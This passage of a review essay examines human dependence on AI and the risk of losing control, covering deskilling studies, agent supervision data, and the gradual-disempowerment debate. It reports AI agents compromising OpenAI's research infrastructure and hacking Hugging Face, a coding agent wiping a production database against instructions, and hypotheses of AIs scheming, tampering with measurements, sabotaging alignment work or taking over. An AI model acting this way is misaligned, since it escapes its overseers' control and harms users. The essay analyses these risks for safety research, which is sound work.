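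The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. Both teams expressed the change as an odds ratio, which is below 1 if doctors found less after using AI. The estimate was 0.69 for the Polish doctors (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for experienced Norwegian doctors (0.76 to 1.12). Both intervals include 0.8, which would be a moderate loss. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not have shown a decline in spotting small ones. And since the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with the AI than without it, they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

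The Norwegian trial is also a small example of institutions successfully giving up an AI system. Three clinics used one for months, removed it on schedule and carried on with no measurable harm. But the doctors had continued to perform every examination themselves, so the clinics were still using the AI only as a second opinion.

### Better results with AI can make stopping more costly

Despite the Polish study's findings, AI can improve medical care, and the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026).

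Colonoscopy trials also show benefits, though less consistently. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. The gain was statistically significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors. The Norwegian trial used the same AI product but showed the reverse pattern. The benefit to doctors, and so perhaps their reliance on the system, seems to depend heavily on the setting.

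These trials compare care with AI to care without it, and they do not test whether doctors who have used AI for years can still work unaided. A hospital could therefore get both the Swedish result and the Polish one, with its patients doing better as long as the AI worked and worse than before if it failed.

Better results can also create dependence without any loss of skill. Even if the doctors in the Danish trial remained as skilled as before, switching off the AI would mean missing adenomas in about 12 more patients out of every 100. A more useful AI has a higher *C* in the stopping rule, so the hospital would need stronger evidence of danger before switching it off.

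### Programmers who learn with AI

The endoscopists had learned their skills before they started using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), working at Anthropic, studied whether people acquire a skill if AI helps them from the start. The 52 participants all programmed in Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

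The group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz (*p* = 0.010). They also did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone. This matters for oversight because someone who supervises an AI programmer mainly needs to recognise when its code is wrong.

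The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
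| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups in the first and last rows both had the AI write their code, but those who then asked questions about it scored more than twice as high and took less than five minutes longer. If that difference is real, people could delegate a task and still learn enough to supervise it. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or able people who would have scored well anyway.

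The experiment also covered only one library and quizzed participants right after the task, so it provides little evidence about what people learn over months of work. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with agents that do the work without a prompt for each step, but they did not test this.

In the first of the earlier trial runs, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens. The cheating shows how hard it has become to find out what people can do without AI, though the participants may only have wanted to finish paid work quickly.

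### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often they do. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

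Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is a plausible way to supervise a competent assistant, and some evidence that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate does not prove that they catch more mistakes. A beginner who sees a bad command can refuse it when the agent asks for permission, but a user who has turned off these requests can only interrupt. The rate would therefore rise even if both noticed the same number of problems. Supervising by interruption also gets harder the longer the agent works. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. To intervene in time, a user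 must be watching and able to recognise the error, and recognising errors was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

Part of the shift may have nothing to do with trust. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some users may have taken a while to configure the tool to their liking. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had completed 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February must have used the agent several times a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let it run from the beginning.

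Asking for approval is not a reliable form of oversight either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. A session with manual approval may therefore involve little oversight, and turning off the requests may reduce oversight less than it seems. The statistics on what users clicked are weak evidence of how carefully they checked.

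If users stop checking, they come closer to passive loss of control, but most of them can still close the program and write the code themselves. They have delegated a great deal, but that alone doesn't show that they have become dependent.

### Developers who prefer not to work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, accidentally found some evidence on that question. In early 2025, it ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. AI made them 19% slower, although Fortune reported that they had expected it to speed them up. METR began a larger version in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. As before, developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one.

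METR (2026) reported trouble recruiting for its study because more developers than before were unwilling to risk having to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. A third compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

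These refusals made the experiment's main result unreliable. Developers from the first study now appeared to be 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the data lacked the people and tasks that stood to gain most.

The developers' refusals to work without AI are closer to a measure of dependence than most figures on AI use, because they concern what people would give up to keep using it. They are still poor evidence that the developers could not work without AI. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, and most did complete tasks unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it acknowledges probably contributed to the refusals. Any developers who would have worked without AI for $150 but not for $50 were able to do without it, though reluctant to.

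Developers may also have overestimated how much they would lose by working without AI. Those in the first study believed that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, so people can be reluctant to give up a tool that helps them little. By 2026 the tools were better, and the reluctance was probably more justified. In either case, if a manager asked these developers whether they could work without AI, their answers would reflect their preferences as well as their abilities.

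### AI companies' use of their own systems

The companies that build AI rely on it more heavily than almost anyone. They are also best placed to notice and correct misalignment in new systems, so their ability to work without those systems matters more than an ordinary software firm's.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June 2026, the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. This ratio counts running time, so eight hours of failed work add as much as eight hours spent solving a hard problem. It is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't measure how much research would stop without the agents.

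The same report also describes a change in how OpenAI researchers get help when their experiments break. They used to ask colleagues in internal channels or at regular office hours. Posts in one of the main channels have declined, attendance at several teams' office hours has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI believes that researchers now take many of these questions to coding agents. A fallback can begin to disappear in this way without anyone deciding to abolish it, as people use it less and its staff move on to other work. The team that ended its office hours still exists and could presumably restart them, so the change is at an early stage and should be easy to reverse.

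OpenAI's agents still often need help from its researchers. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, a second report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Their success varied widely, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Helping the agents this often gives people regular practice, which slows the loss of skill, but they will get less of it as the agents improve.

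According to O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% increase in productivity. METR's first experiment is a reason to treat employees' own estimates with caution.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it placed further restrictions on one class of models, whose share of computing power fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

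The episode is evidence that a leading AI company can halt important work when it sees a serious danger. But the conditions were favourable, because the pause was short and the company could redirect most of the affected computing power. OpenAI paused the training of models, but it has published nothing that indicates how much of its research or safety work could continue if it also had to switch off the agents its researchers use every day.

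Researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's own AI in the investigation and warned that this could weaken their findings. These tools might have shared the faults the researchers were looking for, and the researchers might have had no other practical way to find what the tools missed.

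### Why the cost of stopping remains unmeasured

No study described here measured whether an institution could still stop using AI. This is difficult partly because each method captures only part of the process. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can observe whether people learn but involve few of them, whereas usage data cover huge numbers of people but do not record what they learn. Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 programmers is an example of the first, and the 1.5 million Claude conversations are an example of the second. The paper argues only that large-scale erosion of skills by AI would be hard to detect with existing methods, not that it is happening.

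Anticipatory disinvestment, such as people not training for a job because they expect AI to do it, is even harder to observe. The endoscopy studies compare the same doctors before and after they use AI, so they can detect a doctor getting worse but not a fall in the number of people who train. If fewer people train, a country could become steadily less able to manage without AI even if every working doctor could still pass a test of unaided skill.

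Deeper reliance also makes experiments harder to run. METR struggled to recruit developers willing to give up AI for a few tasks, and asking a whole bank or hospital to do the same would meet much more resistance. Managers would be most reluctant where going without AI would do the most harm, so the organisations that agreed would tend to be those that least needed the test. Researchers have proposed other ways to measure dependence, but studies so far have used the data that were easiest to obtain.

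None of these studies found a loss of control either. The Norwegian clinics removed their AI, METR's developers mostly finished their tasks without it, and OpenAI halted its training runs. The studies offer reasonable evidence that people delegate more as they gain experience, and mixed evidence that they lose skills. But the claim that dependence alone could leave a large institution unable to take back control currently rests on theoretical arguments.

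## The argument that dependence alone can end human control

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, contains the most detailed theoretical argument. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system tried to seize power. They add that making every AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

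### Why institutions serve people

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large institutions broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep institutions that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought.
3. If institutions need less human labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and what institutions produce may drift away from what people want.
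4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so if one stops serving people, the others may follow.
6. If they drift together, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

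The argument rests mainly on institutions' need for human labour and thought. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies two generations later. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order. People easily overlook the influence they have from being needed, because no society has ever been without it.

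The argument therefore involves both people depending on AI and institutions no longer depending on people. The hypothetical hospital's radiologists could once influence it by striking or refusing an unsafe rota, because the wards could not run without them. They lose that influence when AI takes over their work, and the hospital's dependence on the AI makes the change expensive to undo. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

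*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the framework assumes institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is too generous, the later steps of the argument and the policies based on them need re-examining. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that institutions often serve people badly, but thinks modern societies produce so much that even poor service has been good enough. The criticism affects the proposed remedies more than the warning. Institutions that already serve people badly can still get worse, but preserving them as they are would be a poor goal.

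### From lost wages to lost influence

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers, a share that has changed little in over a century. These figures overlap because the first measures what people buy and the second measures what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas gain from supplying it, and because the customer has money, usually earned by doing useful work.

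Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before AI can do all of them. If the model is right, good wages early in automation would not be evidence that workers were safe.

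People who lose their wages also lose most of their influence as customers. People also make fewer economic decisions as companies let AI systems choose whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is thriving by the usual measures.

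Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and people's purchases direct 70 of them. Some decades later it produces 1,000 units, and people's purchases direct 140. People can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%. This is relative disempowerment, and rising incomes could easily hide it. Now suppose that AI-run companies bid for the same land and energy and triple the price of food and housing. The 140 units would then buy less food and housing than the original 70 did, and if prices kept rising, relative disempowerment would become absolute.

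The American figures support the description of today's economy better than they support the forecast. Most output that does not go to labour goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. If labour's share fell to zero, the owners could in principle receive everything, and people as a group would be no poorer. The forecast therefore needs a further reason why owners would lose their income or their say over how companies use it.

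### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers used to spread only so far, because it needed living people to pass it on. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, which would weaken that limit. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is only weak evidence that culture could continue without them.

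States could stop needing people. AI-run businesses could pay the taxes, automated forces could replace soldiers who might disobey, and AI could draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to understand. Elections might continue, but a government that could predict and prevent protest would have less reason to respect the results.

People often answer one part of this argument by pointing to another part of society. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal account from 2025, Kulveit describes people replying that the state will redistribute income, then that democratic culture will restrain the state, and then that economic policy or regulation will protect culture. He finds each answer reasonable alone, but all three rely on institutions that depend less on people than they used to, so all three answers could fail together.

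The process might begin while most people still have jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If such teams win business but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, important work could come to reflect human values less even if no one is replaced. Sharma and colleagues measured low rates of potential disempowerment among Claude users, so this early start remains a conjecture.

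### Accumulating harms and companies that no one can stop

Other researchers describe slow routes to disaster that work through a different mechanism. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or cripples civilisation. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

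Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made public debate almost impossible, and homes are full of insecure connected devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down markets that automated trading had already made unstable. People who no longer trust the news cannot agree on a response, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

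Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be irreversible. Her scenario shows how a society could become fragile without any single AI system being an existential threat. But it includes attackers, faulty systems and a trigger as well as dependence, so it does not show that dependence alone can end human control.

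Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, came closer to that claim in 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and robotic manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their remaining workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. Even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

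In one version, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and "the people depending on them to survive", so they do nothing. A shutdown would now do so much harm that the companies no longer have to appease anyone.

Critch tells the story three times, changing whether companies automate managers or engineers first and whether banks keep up. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives each version. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one member wanders off, and a different person may be in front at every corner. So making one company behave well would not be enough, because others would take its place. The comparison explains the idea clearly, but Critch wrote all three endings, so they don't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

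The story also probably involves AI systems that misbehave. The companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped to produce profitable habits, and this looks like misalignment. One critic asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would maximise production at all. An AI chief executive that served the board would presumably warn the board of the danger and work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories.

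Critch replied that the board itself would tell the AI chief executive to move faster and consult it less often, because rival boards were doing the same. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree, noting that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, whereas 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of what the board wants, errors compound, and every consultation corrects them fully. Then 99% would remain after 100 decisions without consultation, but only 37% after 10,000. A nearly aligned AI could therefore serve a board well under frequent supervision and badly without it. Real errors may cancel out or stay small, so the calculation shows only why "nearly aligned" may not be enough. It also still assumes some misalignment.

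### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave a few people in charge. He guessed that an outcome in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

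If he is right about the few people in charge, dependence would produce an oligarchy rather than loss of control as the safety reports define it. A handful of owners and officials could still direct and stop the AI systems, even if everyone else had lost all influence over them. That outcome might be just as bad for most people, but it would need different remedies.

His economic objection starts from the gap in the wage argument, which is that people who own capital still receive the profits when AI does all the work. AI advisers can also invest for them as skilfully as for any rival. Even if AI systems earned wages, the systems are easy to copy, so competition between them would push wages down towards their running costs, and governments could tax anything left over. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* makes a related argument that if everyone has equally good AI advisers,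 everyone earns the same rate of return and each person's share of the wealth stays roughly fixed. That would still leave people who start with nothing without any wealth.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that in a competitive AI economy people would not keep control by default, even if they owned everything at the start. It compares these owners to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit adds that investors find it hard to hold a share of everything while technology is transforming the economy, and that property rights are only as reliable as the state that enforces them. One of his co-authors pointed out that a pensioner whose savings are stolen may starve because, unlike a worker, they can't earn more money. People who live entirely on investments or benefits would be in the same position.

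The dispute depends on who owns the wealth that is reinvested. Suppose two equal investment funds earn the same return, but one pays out 2% of its wealth each year for people to live on and the other reinvests everything. After 35 years, the first would be about half the size of the second. People have lost nothing if they own both funds, but their share of the economy is shrinking if the second belongs to an AI-run company that no person owns or can direct. Davidson saw no reason for competition to cause this loss, since an owner can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the proceeds.

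Kulveit answers that people may own the income in name but have little say over it. For example, British customs officers collect revenue on behalf of the king, who no longer decides how to spend it. Davidson makes the stronger case about who would legally receive the money, while Kulveit is more convincing on whether legal ownership would still give owners any power.

They disagree about culture in much the same way. Davidson expects people with money to decide which films, news and companions succeed, and to imitate people who are visibly doing well. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence the buyers. But human owners might direct the AI systems that produce it, which would again give a few people power.

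### Whom the AI serves

Davidson also asks how the people who run powerful states and AI companies could lose power if their AI were aligned. There are only a few dozen of them, they have strong reasons to protect their position, and they could ask a truthful AI where events were heading.

Kulveit expects governments to align AI to the institution rather than to its leader. Citizens and officials would resist AI systems that served the president personally, because the republic would be turning into a dictatorship. But if the systems served the state as a whole, people might end up approving decisions that nobody was really making. Davidson found this puzzling, because leaders could see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. Davidson also argued that an AI that served the state ought to pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its citizens.

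Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power. Another commentator objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to others. That history looks more like a series of takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders than a slow drift. The monarchy is therefore poor evidence for a quieter process with AI, though it does not rule one out.

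The reply to the point about truthful AI is that knowing about a danger does not remove the incentives behind it. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because those who refuse may lose their influence long before the hundred years are up. Leaders who want to cooperate must also agree on how to share the gains, and no division is obviously fair. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all the leaders refused, but a leader who refuses alone loses out.

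80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, describes a smaller case. A company's board overrules its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The AI has told the truth and the board remains legally in charge, but the directors learn that overruling the AI is expensive. The case shows how even aligned AI could make people less used to exercising control, but not that boards could never agree on a limit together, with help from regulators and governments.

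Davidson thinks such agreements would be fairly easy, because few parties would have to agree, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. He also tried to make the best case against his view by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their products, rival groups of countries, and customers who preferred flattering AI to truthful AI. Leaders in that world might fail to cooperate, partly because their beliefs had changed to justify what they were doing. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the outcome unlikely.

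### Whether handing over control would be bad

Davidson also objects to the goal of keeping humans in control, because people are often selfish or incompetent and refusing to hand decisions to a better-motivated and more capable AI could be a grave mistake. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* goes further and describes a peaceful future in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit.

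80,000 Hours accepts that some futures under benevolent AI could look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems it regarded as worthy descendants. It worries that people could hand over control by accident, in a way that few of them would endorse. Whether the handover can be reversed therefore matters as much as how well it goes at first. A city that gives its transport planning to AI for ten years may learn that the decision was unwise, but it can correct the mistake only if it can still take the planning back.

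In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit responds to those who expect future AI to solve the problem. He argues that this AI would come from a powerful company or government. By then, weaker AI would already have changed those institutions' incentives and made people less relevant to them. The AI's advice could be excellent by the standards of the institution that built it and still do little for the people outside that institution. Kulveit also mentions a sarcastic reply, that humans would preserve their autonomy by doing exactly what the AI told them, but he calls it a strawman.

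### A middle level of alignment

Davidson believes gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI risks when AI is somewhat misaligned. Badly misaligned AI would seek power, which is the more familiar threat, and well-aligned AI would help people avoid the problem. He doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned for long. Over several years, companies could have millions of AI researchers work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems were aligned enough to make progress, each improvement would make the next one easier. If they were not, they might sabotage the work, which would again be ordinary AI misbehaviour rather than gradual disempowerment.

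He allows for exceptions, such as a system that might pursue a high score instead of solving the problem, but without sabotaging anything. One of Kulveit's co-authors raised the more practical difficulty that the safest methods may make AI slower or less capable, so competing companies may decline to use them. Researchers would then know how to align AI, but misaligned systems would still run much of the economy. This is plausible, but it relies on misalignment, so it supports the claim that competition is dangerous more than the claim that no system needs to misbehave.

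Another critic, writing on a forum, named three properties that would make the scenario much less likely:

- AI systems do not lie egregiously or tamper with measurements when their makers try to prevent it.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is confident that they are fully aligned.
- No global war breaks out that seems worth fighting despite a serious chance of destroying humanity.

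The critic was not sure the first property would hold. He put the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%, and the chance of serious lying or tampering without scheming at perhaps 10%. But he thought losing any of the three properties would be disastrous in many ways, so researchers should work on protecting these properties directly.

One of Kulveit's co-authors largely agreed about the properties but still thought serious disempowerment could happen. Companies can do great harm through selective facts and ruthless optimisation without lying outright. AI systems can end up making the decisions without legal rights if competition leads people to let them. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do. A chief executive who sees a harmful practice can stop it in one company but not among its competitors.

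The critic answered that companies still mostly benefit their shareholders, even when the shareholders know very little. He asked for a concrete story in which the owners lose their purchasing power, no politician wins votes by promising to feed people, and the resources go toward aims that no human endorses. None of the replies supplied one. Without such a story, the argument gives more support to the claim that ordinary people could lose influence than to the claim that everyone could.

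### Misbehaviour first, dependence second

Mowshowitz accepts the argument. In what he calls Phase 1, people must align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where they must keep control of the future while AI becomes better than they are at nearly everything. He regards gradual disempowerment as the default result of Phase 2, even if no AI systems are misaligned, disobey or misunderstand instructions, revolt, or conspire with one another.

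Mowshowitz thinks the argument needs a seventh assumption, that AI systems will increasingly act outside their owners' direct control because autonomous systems get more done and competitors will use them. This bears on the dispute about ownership. A company that wants to maximise sales does best by giving an AI that goal, along with money and freedom to act, and not interfering. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that AI systems in rival countries are unlikely to collude against humans, so they would check one another. Mowshowitz replied that the scenario involves no collusion, and that checks and balances among humans have never protected monkeys.

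The comparison explains why competition between AI systems would not automatically protect people. It also assumes that people would have no more control over AI than monkeys have over humans. But people design, train and buy AI systems, and Phase 2 assumes they have succeeded in aligning them. The seventh assumption therefore needs a reason why owners would lose that advantage, and efficiency is only a reason for them to supervise less. An owner who lets an AI act at its own discretion for a year may still be able to change its instructions afterwards.

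Mowshowitz sees one hopeful plan, which is to solve alignment and then ask the aligned AI how to avoid disempowerment. The plan could fail if people had already taken irreversible steps, such as releasing very powerful models to everyone. He therefore separates the moment when humanity loses its last realistic way out from any later extinction, and thinks that loss could come years earlier. A "gradual" process can also be quite fast, and one summary he discusses puts the whole process at five to ten years.

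Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first. But the phases would probably overlap. Companies are reorganising their work around AI now, while alignment is unsolved, so some of the dependence expected in Phase 2 will already exist if a system misbehaves in Phase 1. Kulveit and one of his co-authors also think gradual disempowerment makes coups or an AI takeover more likely, which would mean that dependence can contribute to a rapid loss of control too.

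### What "aligned" means in the dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "aligned". Kulveit and colleagues apply it to societies as well as AI systems, to describe how well something satisfies what people want. An economy can therefore be misaligned in their sense while every AI system in it follows its instructions. When critics say the scenario relies on misalignment, they usually mean that an AI system is misaligned. *Gradual Disempowerment* denies that the scenario needs this, and its phrase "misaligned economy" does not imply otherwise.

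Even for a single AI system, "aligned" can mean different things. Kulveit says his argument holds if it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregiously bad choices. He concedes that the argument fails if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. An AI that meets the lower standard might help one company outcompete another without trying to protect people's influence, while one that meets the higher standard would treat the loss of that influence as a reason to stop. The claim that aligned AI would prevent disempowerment is therefore largely true by definition under the higher standard and uncertain under the lower one.

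Agreeing on a definition did not settle the matter. Davidson said that even if AI met only Kulveit's lower standard, he would still be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Their remaining disagreement is mostly factual: whether owners can still direct companies they no longer supervise, whether leaders can agree to hold back, and whether alignment improves faster than institutions lose their need for people. Both sides are forecasting how an economy that does not yet exist would work, and neither has tested its forecasts.

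Whether a good handover would be a loss is a question of values. Two people could agree that AI systems would run everything, that everyone would be rich and healthy, and that nobody could ever reverse the arrangement, and still disagree about whether it was a success or a catastrophe. Under the safety reports' definition, it could be a loss of control even if the result was good.

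## Dependence as the precondition and misbehaviour as the trigger

Other researchers give dependence a smaller role. In their view, giving AI systems important work and wide access makes a disaster possible, but people lose control only when a system malfunctions or pursues the wrong goal. At the hypothetical hospital, a software error that misplaces a decimal point in a drug dose is a nuisance in the first year, because a pharmacist checks every dose and corrects it. Years later, when nobody checks the doses and the wards cannot run without the system, the same error could kill patients for weeks, and switching the system off would harm others.

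### A state of vulnerability and a trigger

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit model of this kind. It comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models can deceive the people who test them. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably enter a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have or could get the means to cause loss of control. They call the event that then sets off the loss of control a catalyst, or trigger. They compare the vulnerability and the trigger to a bomb's explosives and the spark that ignites them, since neither does much harm alone.

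People can decide separately on three parts of an AI system's access: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is the job the system does and where it does it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a much less dangerous context than one that helps to select targets. Affordances are the means of acting that the system's surroundings provide, such as a connection to a mail server. Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with those means. For example, an assistant may be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts.

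The trigger can be misalignment or a pure malfunction. Stix and colleagues illustrate pure malfunction with OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain rare string of letters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. The fault came from how the models handled a string they never used, so it could occur without a wrong goal.

Stix and colleagues hold that loss of control requires both a state of vulnerability and a trigger. In one of their examples, a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The agent plainly misbehaved, but this trigger alone did not lead to loss of control, because the agent had access to little else and people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues classify such events as "deviation", which is less severe than loss of control.

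They expect a state of vulnerability because AI will become more capable and people will gain more by giving it access. A government might at first keep AI out of its power grid, then let it forecast demand, and later let it switch lines on and off because human operators react too slowly. AI systems might also expand their own access, but the model doesn't depend on this, because the pressure to compete, which Hendrycks and colleagues blame for growing dependence, is enough to make people grant more access.

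### Why the model requires a malfunction

Stix and colleagues consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, which they define to include misalignment. This contradicts Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended. If Stix and colleagues are right about every kind of loss of control, dependence alone is never enough to cause it.

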